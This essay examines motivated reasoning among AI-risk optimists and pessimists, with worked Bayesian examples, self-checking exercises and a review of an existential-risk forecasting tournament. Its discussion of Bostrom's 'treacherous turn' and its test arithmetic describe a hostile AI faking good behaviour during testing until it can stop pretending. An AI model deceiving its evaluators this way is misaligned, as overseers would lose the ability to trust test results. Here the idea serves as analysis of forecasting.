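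Few arguments about superintelligence are as complete as the one for benzene. Yudkowsky admits that reliance on authority never quite disappears, since judging a step may take intuitions that a listener would need decades of experience to develop. One commenter on his essay adds that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. All four arguments for a kind superintelligence have at least one important step that depends on this sort of intuitive judgement. If the programmer says that a clever mind would "probably" act on what it knows about cruelty, her friend can check the logic around this step, but he has to trust her judgement for the "probably". If he knows about her dread, he can reasonably give that judgement less weight.

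A motive can also affect what an argument leaves out. Another commenter describes a drug company whose scientists know that one side effect could ruin their product. They work hard and honestly, and prove that the drug doesn't cause it. But they have spent nearly all their time on that question, and the drug may harm people in some way nobody looked for. Their motive doesn't weaken the proof, but it gives readers a reason to look for questions the scientists didn't ask.

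In his essay, Yudkowsky suggests as a rule of thumb that when people have given technical arguments, we should consider those first and not expect to learn much about the subject by psychoanalysing the people involved. He also suggests being especially suspicious of accusations about a belief's origins when we already dislike the belief. It is awkward, given these rules, that he has called other people's hopes "hopium", but the rules allow it because he also answered their arguments.

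### What pessimists might want

Critics of AI alarm can make a similar charge against pessimists. Tom, an invented example, read about extinction from AI when he was nineteen and moved across the country to share a house with people who had read the same essays. He met his wife there. He now runs a small charity whose donors give because they expect a catastrophe, and he has told several newspapers that humanity has ten years left.

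Tom doesn't want anyone to die. But if he decided that the danger was slight, he could lose his salary and some of his friends, and he would have to tell the newspapers that he had been wrong. He might also miss feeling that his work matters more than almost anybody else's. *Apocalypse of the Gaps*, an anonymous polemic, more rudely attributes "a messiah complex" and "a holy sense of purpose" to people like Tom. Other pessimists may have no such stake and simply dislike change. A translator who hates what software has done to her profession could welcome a reason to ban it.

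An experienced forecaster made the point about group identity when discussing the rationalists, the community that formed around LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The forecaster described them as a fairly small group with a strong sense of superiority to outsiders, and said the belief that AI is very dangerous is close to the core of their identity. Such groups aren't known for weighing evidence calmly on the questions that define them. The forecaster allowed that rationalists might be an exception because they prize changing one's mind, and said he or she had moved some way towards their view of the risk.

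These motives differ from the optimist's. The programmer would be relieved if the future were benign, whereas Tom gains from believing in a catastrophe, or from being known to believe in it, but not from the catastrophe itself. So the counter-charge is motivated reasoning but not wishful thinking. That doesn't make it weaker, because Tom has been arguing one side for years. In the experiments described earlier, people's judgements shifted a little in favour of a team they had joined only minutes before, and people who knew which side they would have to argue were more swayed by it.

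A pessimist might give a warning 90% of the time when disaster is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the rewards of belonging raise the 30% to 70%, his warning loses value as evidence in the same way the optimist's endorsement did.

Another explanation attributes the alarm to pessimism. One sceptic writing on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) starts from Tali Sharot's finding that people tend to be hopeful about their own lives and despairing about their country. In an August 2023 survey, more than half of Americans said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. The sceptic notes that the public was also suspicious of nuclear power and genetic engineering, and that people tend to overvalue what they already have and avoid what they can't predict. In this account, experts share the alarm because of motivated reasoning,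 since clever people are good at building an argument around an emotion.

The first part does more to explain why people would believe the warning than why anyone gave it. A gloomy public may accept a warning too easily, but the people who first gave this one were mostly enthusiastic about technology. Being more concerned than excited is also far from expecting extinction. The second part would explain any view that clever people hold. The sceptic doesn't accuse any particular researcher, though, and says readers should judge the argument on its merits. After criticism in the comments, the sceptic agreed that armchair psychoanalysis isn't much use, but still supported correcting for biases that affect whole populations.

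### AI doom as religion

Many critics compare the fear of AI with religious belief. An essay for the Social Science Research Council sets that fear beside a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody predicted an apocalypse. Those failed predictions are a good reason to start with low odds when a stranger announces the end of the world. They are weaker evidence about any one argument, and a list of extinction predictions can only ever contain failures, because nobody would be left to add one that came true.

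In *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, a student of philosophy and religion is 95% sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble religious narratives and that this should make them at least somewhat less credible, but is unsure how much less. The amount depends on how often a true warning would show the same resemblance. If a superintelligence were about to kill everyone, an accurate account of it would also feature a being of immense power, a few people sounding the alarm, and very little time. If 80% of true warnings of extinction and 90% of false ones would sound religious, the resemblance would multiply the odds of extinction by about 0.89, lowering a 20% chance to about 18%.

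The comparison to religion also fits the optimists. *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (Religion News Service, 2026) describes scholars who see the same religious pattern in hopeful and fearful movements. One hopeful movement is cosmism, which the computer scientist Ben Goertzel envisioned as people merging with technology and fulfilling most of what religions promise. If resembling a faith counts against a forecast of apocalypse, it should also count against a forecast of paradise.

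Danaher's comparison in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* is more useful because it doesn't involve motives. Atheists sometimes point to a deer that burns to death unseen in a forest fire. Its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a good God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know far too little to conclude that suffering serves no greater good just because it seems to serve none. Danaher finds the same kind of reply in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics suggest testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that a hostile AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which he calls a treacherous turn.

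Danaher is sympathetic to people who worry about AI, and says that he wants to debug their argument rather than ridicule it. He thinks the move could either reduce their position to absurdity or give everyone else another reason to join them. Which of these is right depends partly on how well a hostile AI could hide. Suppose it would misbehave in 20% of tests, and a kind one in 5%. Then a test gives these factors in favour of kindness:

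misbehaves: 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25

behaves well: 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19

One good result should raise a person's confidence that the AI is kind from 50% to 54%. Ten would raise it to about 85% if the tests were independent, though they probably wouldn't be, since an AI that can fake its way through one test can probably do the same on the next. A pessimist may therefore give good behaviour very little weight. But if he counts every bad result against kindness and gives the good ones no weight, he has made a mistake in arithmetic, which anyone can point out without asking about his motive for predicting doom.

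### Pessimists who hoped to be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have responded to the suggestion that they are simply gloomy. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they say they are much more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. They believe in the goodness of humanity and think a wonderful future is likely if people avoid wiping themselves out. In a footnote, they describe themselves as realists by temperament rather than optimists or pessimists.

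If this is accurate, it's a good answer to anyone who attributes their view to general gloom or dislike of change. It doesn't rule out the motives that Tom has. A person can be delighted by nuclear power and still be reluctant to abandon a prediction that made him famous. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on arguments rather than their temperament, and they want readers to examine those instead of counting cheerful and gloomy stories. Their own argument resembles the earlier one from starting odds. They compare predicting a good outcome from superintelligence to predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. They say nobody should expect either outcome unless somebody powerful is aiming for it, and they call it wishful thinking to imagine that the future will take that one narrow path. So they also accuse others of wishful thinking, but only after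 giving a reason to think the path is narrow, which an optimist can dispute directly.

Other pessimists say they wanted to reach the opposite conclusion. A participant in one online discussion observed that most people who fear AI are also enthusiastic about it. They expect that a safe superintelligence could save their families from disease and death, and this participant is strongly tempted to overrate any argument for safety and say "let's build it". Nielsen (2024) gives a similar account in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. He worked on AI for several years before he began to doubt that he should. He found the conflict "sometimes gut-wrenching", because science was part of his identity as well as his career, and he wondered whether his life's work had been a mistake.

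Reluctance can make a person's word worth more. The judge in the earlier example had a wish that raised her chance of wrongly endorsing a benign future from 30% to 70%. That multiplies her odds of endorsing it by about 5.4. If the wish has the same effect when a benign future really is coming, her 90% becomes 98%. Suppose she nevertheless forecasts disaster. The factor for a benign future is then

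0.02 ÷ 0.30 = 1/15

and a listener who began at 50% should fall to about 6%. A judge with no wish would have taken him only to 12.5%. The wish filters out weak evidence, so whatever changed her mind was probably strong. This does depend on the assumption. If the wish sways her only when disaster is coming, and the 90% stays at 90%, her forecast of disaster is worth less than an unbiased judge's, and should take him only to 25%.

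Converts' memories of having hoped for something else are hard to check and may be exaggerated. Motives also change after a conversion. Tom may have hated the conclusion when he was nineteen, which would make his change of mind fairly impressive. His continued belief adds much less now that it pays his salary.

### Explanations that fit every belief

Both sides have a plausible story about the other's motives. A participant in another forum discussion objected that such stories are too easy to vary. If someone says that AI experts exaggerate the danger because it makes their work seem important, someone else can say that AI developers play it down because that protects their profits and makes their work look wonderful. The rest of the argument also stays the same if you replace AI with nuclear war or climate change.

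The objection can be put in terms of Bayes factors. If a critic could find a believable motive for 95% of the people whose beliefs were distorted by one, and for 95% of the people whose beliefs weren't, then finding a motive would have a Bayes factor of 1. It would be no evidence that the motive had affected the belief. Klement's account also implies that wishful thinking undermines an argument from what people believe only if it is the best explanation for their belief, not just a possible one.

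Nielsen shows how easy it can be to find an explanation other than motivated reasoning. The programmer John Carmack declined to consider whether science might one day discover a cheap and simple recipe for catastrophe. Nielsen thinks motivated reasoning is unlikely here because he considers Carmack too thoughtful and honest. He suspects instead that people acquire different intuitions from thousands of hours of training. Physicists and chemists develop a sense of how much power is hidden in matter, and economists develop a sense of scarcity, so they disagree about what science is likely to find. This explanation could also be too easy to vary, but it does predict that opinions will differ by profession, even among people who are equally frightened.

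The objection doesn't apply to a charge that rests on facts that would be different if the charge were false. Suppose the programmer's friend tells her that in March, when they were arguing about her boss, she said clever people are no kinder than anyone else. In April, he says, a week after she stopped sleeping, she accepted without question that clever machines would be kind, and she hasn't explained the difference. He has named the motive, the step where he thinks it affected her reasoning, and when it happened. She could refute him by showing that she had changed her mind about her boss too, or that she had learned something in between. He couldn't use the same facts to accuse her of wanting doom, and they have nothing to do with nuclear war.

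Somebody could make an equally specific charge against Tom. Perhaps he told his donors about a test of 20 conversations in which an AI lied, but dismissed as too small a test of 500 in which it told the truth. Either of them might still have an innocent explanation, since different starting beliefs can justify treating two pieces of evidence differently. But the reason Tom gave for rejecting the larger test applies even more to the smaller one, and he should be able to see that whatever he wants to be true.

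### Making the charge in public

Some people who think motivated reasoning is common among optimists are reluctant to say so in public. The participant who felt tempted to say "let's build it" had studied cognitive biases for years and thought motivated reasoning was everywhere, had large effects and went mostly unrecognised. But most people hear it as a hostile accusation, and accusing one side could split the debate into two camps that no longer listen to each other. Lewis similarly worried that each side would use Bulverism as a weapon until nobody trusted reasoning at all.

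Public writing about AI already contains a good deal of argument from motive. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) offers to infer the different camps' motives from words such as "safety", "ethics" or "security", and introduces the people who fear extinction as "The Doomsayers". *Defense against discourse* describes an article in which Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists by social group and incentive without really engaging with their arguments. She wrote that futurists who looked forward to superintelligent machines were willing to put hardware in their brains because they were mostly white men who had never been oppressed. *Defense against discourse* calls this kind of response "sad but reasonable". It can be reasonable for a reader who can't check the arguments, since she has little to go on except who is speaking and what they stand to gain. But it gives the futurists nothing to answer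 except claims about their own backgrounds.

Keeping quiet also has a drawback. People who believe a bias is distorting the debate but never mention it are leaving something they think is important out of their public reasoning. One remedy the same participant suggests is to mention the motives on both sides every time. This is polite, but it could mislead if the motives aren't equally strong, and the participant thinks the motives for optimism are stronger on average. Another is to say only that the question is difficult and has no good precedents, so everyone should examine the arguments with great care. None of these writers measured whether accusations of bias polarise the debate about AI, so the size of that harm is a matter of judgement.

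A specific charge of motivated reasoning usually contains an objection that doesn't depend on the motive. The programmer's friend can ask her why clever machines should be kinder than her clever boss, without mentioning her sleep. He would learn something about superintelligence from a good answer. If she doesn't have one, she may notice the gap herself, and she is more likely to admit it than if he had started by telling her she was afraid.

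## Tests a forecaster can run on their own reasoning

A forecaster can look for gaps in her own argument, and she knows more than any critic about what she has read and how it made her feel.

Resolving to be objective seems to do very little to prevent motivated reasoning. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) repeatedly told students to set their feelings aside, rate political arguments fairly and be as objective as possible. On average, the students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and the effect was clearest among those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly.

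Intelligence doesn't seem to offer much protection either. Kahan (2013) found that people who scored highest on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first answer before trusting it, were the most likely to reason in favour of their ideology. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, claims that ability makes bias worse have failed to replicate, but knowledge, intelligence and skill don't usually reduce it. Knowing about the bias doesn't cure it either, as the essay's author had researched motivated reasoning for years and still found it interfering with the essay through a fear of writing badly.

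A better plan is to write down something that could prove embarrassing, such as a reading log or a list of thoughts. Six exercises of this kind are worth doing in order, starting with one that makes frightening material easier to read.

Ruth, a hypothetical pharmacist with two young children, gives the kindness assumption a probability of 90%. Her main reason is Christiano's argument that humans use some resources to help weaker creatures even though evolution didn't select for this, so a superintelligence would probably have a trace of kindness too, and a trace would be enough. She writes down the 90% before she starts the tests.

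### Picture the bad outcome first

In *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Yudkowsky (2008) recommends assuming that a feared outcome will happen and working out what one would do, before weighing any evidence about it. A man who can't bear to think about losing his job would first calculate how long his savings would last and look at what other employers are offering. Then he can judge fairly whether he is likely to survive next month's layoffs.

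Yudkowsky's method is to imagine a bad situation before asking how likely it is. The idea is that imagining it takes less courage than asking, and makes asking easier afterwards. Imagining the situation doesn't commit the forecaster to believing it will happen. Yudkowsky does this with ideas that scare him and that he still believes to be false. He offers no experiment to show that the method works.

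The method is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky's reassurance that people come to terms even with paralysis doesn't help here. But Ruth can still plan how she would live with the forecast of extinction. She supposes that the kindness assumption is false and that nobody has found another way to make a superintelligence safe, then asks what she would do on Monday morning.

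Her first attempt is eight sentences long, and five of them are reasons why it won't happen. Yudkowsky warns that this is most people's first impulse. The next evening she does better. She would keep her job, go on saving for the children's education in case she was wrong, visit her mother more often, and give some money to people working on the problem. She then estimates the probability again, at 85%, although she has read nothing new.

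If an estimate falls once the alternative has become less frightening, fear may have been keeping it high. But Ruth's fell only slightly, and picturing an event in detail can make it seem more likely, so the exercise may have added a bias instead of removing one. Her five sentences of argument are better evidence. They suggest she finds the outcome hard to think about, which supports the first part of the charge, that she dreads the alternative, but they don't show that dread produced her 90%. If she had felt nothing, she might have been free of dread or might just not have imagined very much.

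### Log the reading on each side

In the log, a forecaster records everything she reads on the question, along with which side it takes, who recommended it and whether she finished it. She can use her browser history to fill in the months before she started the log.

Some imbalance in what people choose to read is normal. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. Researchers typically asked people for their view, or had them make a decision, and then offered them a list of articles, half of which agreed with them. The odds ratio for choosing material that agreed with them was 1.92, which means that someone choosing between one article from each side would pick the one that agreed with them about 66% of the time. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people seek out the other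 side close to one time in three.

People preferred agreeable material more strongly on questions connected to their values, such as abortion and euthanasia. Converted in the same way, the odds were about 2.5 to 1 on those questions, compared with 1.5 to 1 on others. The preference was also stronger among people who lacked confidence in their view than among people who felt sure of it.

These studies mostly measured confirmation bias, because they compared what people read with what they already believed. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of dread. People tended to choose reassuring information when researchers suggested that their health was under threat. This preference may have outweighed any wish to defend their own opinion, though the researchers call these conclusions tentative.

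A forecaster can have a lopsided reading log without avoiding opposing views, for instance if her friends and newsletters are all hopeful. A balanced log can also mislead. In an older experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, people chose more opposing material when it looked easy to refute, so a log should also record how good each piece was. When opposing material was more useful to people, for instance because they were preparing for a debate, they preferred it by about 2 to 1. Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, report that the usual preference for agreeable material reverses when people interact online. Somebody who often argues with pessimists on a forum could therefore have a balanced log without ever having considered that the pessimists might be right.

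The first exercise could also distort this one. Hart and colleagues classed people who had just thought about their own death as more committed to their views, and more committed people had a stronger preference for material that agreed with them. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing some effects of thinking about death, but waiting a week between the two exercises is easy.

Ruth opened 32 pieces in three months, and 23 of them (72%) were hopeful. Most came from two newsletters by optimists. To separate her choices from theirs, she asks her brother for a list of 20 titles, ten from each side, and picks six hopeful and four grim ones to read. Someone with no preference would pick six or more hopeful titles about a third of the time, so this is hardly evidence that she avoids grim pieces, although knowing the purpose of the exercise probably made her more even-handed. She can't tell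 from her log whether wishful thinking shaped her reading, but she has read too little of the opposing case and should fix that whatever the cause.

### Count the hostile thoughts

Next, the forecaster reads the best opposing argument she can find, ideally one that an opponent has picked, and writes down every thought as it occurs. Afterwards she marks and counts the hostile ones. She does the same with an argument for her own side, because the counts are informative only when compared.

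Taber and Lodge used a version of this. They recruited 126 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University for one experiment and 136 for another, and first measured their attitudes to gun control and affirmative action. In one task, each student saw the sources of 16 hidden arguments, such as the National Rifle Association, and could open eight. The most knowledgeable students chose 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. Those who opposed stricter gun control, for example, opened about six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

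In another task, the students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it while a computer secretly timed them. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with. The most knowledgeable students and those with the strongest attitudes spent 4–7 seconds longer, which is the 25–50% increase mentioned earlier. In the second experiment, students also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments, averaging about 2.5 thoughts per argument. They listed far more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about those they agreed with, and nearly all their thoughts about the opposing arguments were attacks.

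The students all read equal numbers of arguments on each side, but those who rated the arguments most unevenly ended up with more extreme attitudes. Those who rated them more evenly showed no significant change. The count is worth taking seriously because a reader who attacks every unwelcome argument can become more certain even after balanced reading.

Hostility to a new argument doesn't prove bias. Taber and Lodge are somewhat sympathetic to the view that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their paper, because an attitude formed through a lot of thought deserves some weight against a new argument. To tell whether her hostility comes from a wish or from ordinary confidence, a forecaster can repeat the exercise on a belief that she holds just as firmly but doesn't care about.

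Ruth reads Byrnes's argument that superintelligence will be ruthless by default and lists the 14 thoughts she has while reading, 11 of them hostile. She lists five for Christiano's argument, one of them hostile. She is also about 90% sure that a cough syrup works no better than honey, and wouldn't mind being wrong. When she reads the best case for the syrup, five of her nine thoughts are hostile. She attacks the frightening argument more than the boring one, but with such small numbers and such different texts, the gap could easily be due to chance.

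The next day she looks at the 11 hostile thoughts again. Four of them give a reason to doubt a particular step in Byrnes's argument, so she can build objections from them. The other seven are remarks such as "surely not" and "how depressing". These are a moderate sign that something other than the argument's faults was making her resist it.

### Swap the conclusion

In *The Scout Mindset*, the writer Julia Galef collects thought experiments for people who want to see things as they are, not as they wish they were. In her selective sceptic test, a person asks how credible she would find some evidence if it supported the other side. In the double standard test, she asks whether she is judging one person or group by a standard she wouldn't apply to another. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) gives a political example. In 2009, a Democrat considering his party's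 plan to abolish the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, imagined how he would have felt if George W. Bush had tried something similar, and realised he wouldn't have liked it at all. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* calls the selective sceptic test a variation of the double standard test. This seems right, since both check for consistency and differ mainly in whether they apply to evidence or to people.

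This exercise has better experimental support than the other five. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The request to be unbiased made little difference. The students who imagined the opposite result no longer favoured the study that agreed with them, and they didn't report that their views had become more extreme.

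That is encouraging because the successful instruction is almost exactly Galef's test. But the students judged short descriptions of studies, and an experimenter told them what to do. The experiment also used the approach of a 1979 study that Taber and Lodge criticise for asking people whether their attitudes had changed instead of measuring attitudes before and after.

Listing too many alternative outcomes can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently were more inclined to feel they had known the result all along than people asked for two. Thinking of ten is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that few exist. A forecaster probably does better with two or three serious alternatives than with a long list.

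To apply the test to AI, the forecaster keeps the form of her argument and changes the ending to something horrible. Ruth writes:

*Humans often enjoy having power over weaker creatures, although evolution never aimed at that. So a superintelligence would probably have a trace of the same taste, and a trace of its resources would be enough to torment everyone.*

She immediately rejects this, arguing that we can't learn much about machines from one species. Then she notices that her own argument is about the same species.

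A forecaster who swaps an argument's kind ending for a horrible one may have good reason to find one version more convincing, because the swap can also change how plausible the premises are. For example, one argument says that a clever mind would see that cruelty is wrong. The swapped version says that a clever mind would see that kindness is wrong. Almost nobody believes kindness is wrong, so rejecting that version isn't evidence of motivated reasoning. Forecasters can therefore learn more by writing down their objection to the horrible version and checking whether it also applies to the original than by comparing how convincing the two feel.

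Ruth tries to defend treating the two arguments differently. She thinks people spend more on protecting weaker creatures than on hurting them for pleasure. If she is right, kindness is more likely than cruelty to appear in another mind. But that doesn't answer her objection that humans are a single case. She had raised that objection to the argument for cruelty within seconds, but not to the argument for kindness. This is the clearest sign so far that a wish has affected her judgement. Even if no wish was involved, she now has no reply to an objection to her main argument.

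### Note when the search stopped

People also have to decide when they have read enough. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, compares this to buying a house. The buyer has no fixed list of houses to compare, so she keeps looking until she decides to choose. If she has a hidden reason to like the current favourite, that also gives her a hidden motive to stop looking.

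Yudkowsky suggests suspecting motivated stopping when someone settles on a comfortable answer without looking at evidence that would be quick and easy to get. They may not have checked an obvious website, or spent five minutes by the clock trying to think of a better option. The opposite fault is motivated continuation, where the evidence so far favors an unwelcome answer and the person insists on waiting for more, preferably something expensive that nobody can get soon. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker and a consultant to tobacco firms, who maintained that nobody had established that smoking causes lung cancer.

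Even a reader who judges every essay correctly can go wrong by stopping at a convenient moment. Suppose that two thirds of essays would favour kindness if superintelligence were going to be kind, and one third if it weren't, and suppose that it won't be. A reader who decides in advance to read five essays will find that most of them favour kindness

51/243 ≈ 21% of the time.

Another reader stops as soon as the favourable essays outnumber the unfavourable ones, and gives up after five if they never do. She will stop on the hopeful side

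1/3 + 2/27 + 8/243 ≈ 44% of the time.

If both readers start at even odds, the one who decides when to stop as she reads will finish at 67%, which fairly summarizes what she has read. But she ends up leaning the wrong way more than twice as often as the reader who fixed the number of essays beforehand. The problem is worse if she stops because she can guess what the next essay will argue, since her guess is also evidence and she has left it out.

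Forecasters can decide in advance how much to read, and record at the end how the answer felt and what they hadn't yet read. The record helps because memories of relief aren't reliable months later. Relief is also ambiguous, since people feel it when they solve a crossword. Everyone has to stop reading at some point, so it matters how much easily available evidence was left.

Ruth can tell when she stopped looking into the question from a message she sent her sister at 11.40 on a Sunday night, saying "I think I can stop worrying about this." She had just finished reading Christiano's case. Soares's reply was on the same page and would have taken her ten minutes to read. She may have gone to bed because she had an early shift the next day, but that doesn't explain why she hasn't gone back in the six weeks since. This looks like motivated stopping, and she can correct it by reading the reply.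 If she then announces that nobody can judge the matter until a superintelligence exists, she should suspect motivated continuation.

### Let an opponent mark the summary

In the last exercise, the forecaster writes a one-page case against her view, as persuasively as she can, and gives it to someone who agrees with that case. The opponent marks anything missing or distorted and says whether he would sign it. Some people call this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a human in conversation.

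Mistakes in the summary are useful when they form a pattern. If the forecaster gets the easy parts right but leaves out the step that would make the bad outcome likely, she may have read that step without taking it in. One missing detail is more likely to be an ordinary slip. The opponent marking the summary isn't neutral, and may pass a poor one out of politeness or fail a good one because it doesn't sound alarmed enough, so it helps to ask two opponents who don't know each other.

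Ruth gives her page to Martin, an invented colleague who expects AI to kill everyone. He corrects her claim that pessimists think a superintelligence would hate people, explaining that most of them expect indifference, and says he would sign everything else. So Ruth understands the case against her, and a critic can't fairly say she refused to look at it.

She can pass this test and still be thinking wishfully, because she can know the opposing case well without doubting her own. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, a summary of a meta-analysis and several experiments, reports that people often study opposing material closely and remember it fairly well, because they don't necessarily defend an attitude by avoiding attacks on it.

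Ruth's swapped argument and the reply she hadn't read give her the most to work on, and she can address both without deciding whether she was afraid. How far she should move from 90% is a separate question and depends mainly on how good her argument looks after she has considered the objection.

### The swap test on a pessimist

Leon, also invented, puts the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone at 90%. One of his arguments is that humans have driven many weaker species to extinction, so a superintelligence will do the same to humans. Swapping the ending gives:

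*Humans protect many weaker species at some cost to themselves. So a superintelligence will protect humans.*

Leon answers that humans are one species with a peculiar evolutionary history, and that nobody can draw conclusions about machines from them. Ruth made the same objection to the argument about cruelty, and it counts just as much against Leon's argument about extinct species.

Leon can reply that people wiped out many of those species without meaning to, by taking their land and food, and that a machine with almost any goal could use land and energy too. That is reasonable, but it is Soares's argument about resources and doesn't depend on the extinct species. If Leon had been counting them as further evidence, he was overestimating how much evidence he had.

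Leon then tries the test on another of his arguments, that very few of the goals a mind could have include human survival, so a superintelligence almost certainly won't want humans to survive. The swapped version is that very few possible goals include human extinction, so a superintelligence almost certainly won't want that either. Leon accepts this, but points out that a superintelligence could kill humans by taking what they need, without wanting them dead. He has given a reason why the two cases differ, so he isn't using a double standard. But that reason is his argument about resources again. The three arguments for doom that he had thought were separate depend heavily on this one, and an optimist who doubted it would have good grounds for doubting his 90%.

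None of this suggests that Leon dreads anything. Pride or loyalty to friends would explain an inflated forecast of doom better than dread would, and Galef has tests for both. In the conformity test, he asks whether he would still hold the view if the people around him gave it up. Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* describes the outsider test, in which he imagines what someone else would do if they were suddenly in his position, without the burden of his past decisions. Leon thinks such a person would probably say about 70%. But he made that person up, and may have given them a number he was comfortable with. He would learn more by showing his arguments to a real stranger and asking for a probability before mentioning his own.

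## What forecasting tournaments and surveys can show

Ruth and Leon could inspect only their own reasoning. If dread makes many people think a bad AI outcome less likely, it should also affect the forecasts of large groups in ways that researchers can look for:

1. People who find extinction more horrible should rate it less likely than people who mind it less.
2. Two groups that differ in dread should disagree more about dreadful outcomes than about neutral technical ones, such as an AI's score on a mathematics test.
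3. The disagreement should outlast a discussion of the evidence, since hearing more arguments doesn't make extinction any less dreadful.

Only the first prediction is specific to dread. People with different beliefs about how fast the world changes could also agree about next year's test scores, disagree about extinction, and still disagree after months of discussion. Confirming the second and third predictions would therefore be weak evidence of motivated reasoning, and testing the first requires measuring dread.

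### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases, explained their reasoning, and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

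According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports medians for extinction caused by AI of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

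Suppose that both groups had the same evidence, that the experts felt no dread, and that dread explains the whole difference between the groups' AI forecasts. The experts' odds are about 8 times the superforecasters', so λL in the earlier model of dread would have to be about 2.1. That is nearly ten times the average in the first four experiments with shocks and lost money. A bias of the size found in those experiments would have lowered an unbiased forecast of 0.47% only to 0.38%.

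In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratio between their odds was almost the same for both. A commenter on the announcement quotes median forecasts of extinction through nuclear war of 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, which makes the experts' odds about 7.5 times as high. The ratio is the more relevant comparison because dread should multiply people's odds rather than add a fixed number of percentage points. The gap in percentage points seems to support the charge of motivated reasoning, since a belief that AI will be kind can comfort people about AI but not about nuclear war, but the similar ratios do not show that difference.

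Extinction kills everyone in both cases, so a general dread of it could produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise because superforecasters habitually give very low odds to things that have never happened, or because specialists tend to overrate the danger they study. Whatever makes the groups differ on nuclear war could also make them differ on AI, even if nobody holds a wishful belief about superintelligence.

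Forecasters who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed strongly about extinction. This fits the second prediction, but the indicators were also nearer in time, and people had more evidence about them. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, but scarce evidence also leaves more room for honest disagreement. A better comparison would use a neutral question as remote as extinction, such as how much of the world's electricity computers will use in 2100.

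### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants have offered mundane explanations for the lack of movement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another doubted that people could discuss such complex topics well in comment threads, and a third wondered whether team identities had made both sides stubborn. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had barely seen the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

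The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), also consider bias in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been updating carefully on clues about the distant future, but less so if they had been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how much long-range risk other participants saw.

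This suggestion of confirmation bias concerns pessimists, and the extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence for it. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans can be alarmed about 2100 and calm about next year without being biased. Misjudging other people's forecasts is a definite error, since the organisers could compare the guesses with what the others had written, but someone who makes that error can still be right about AI.

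The experts who took part weren't a random sample, either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suspects that experts willing to spend months on such a project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would raise their estimates. If so, part of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from who signed up and stayed.

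The wording of a question can matter far more than any of this. When the researchers asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had a view. Still, a very low estimate from a member of the public may reflect how the question was asked rather than wishful thinking.

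### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

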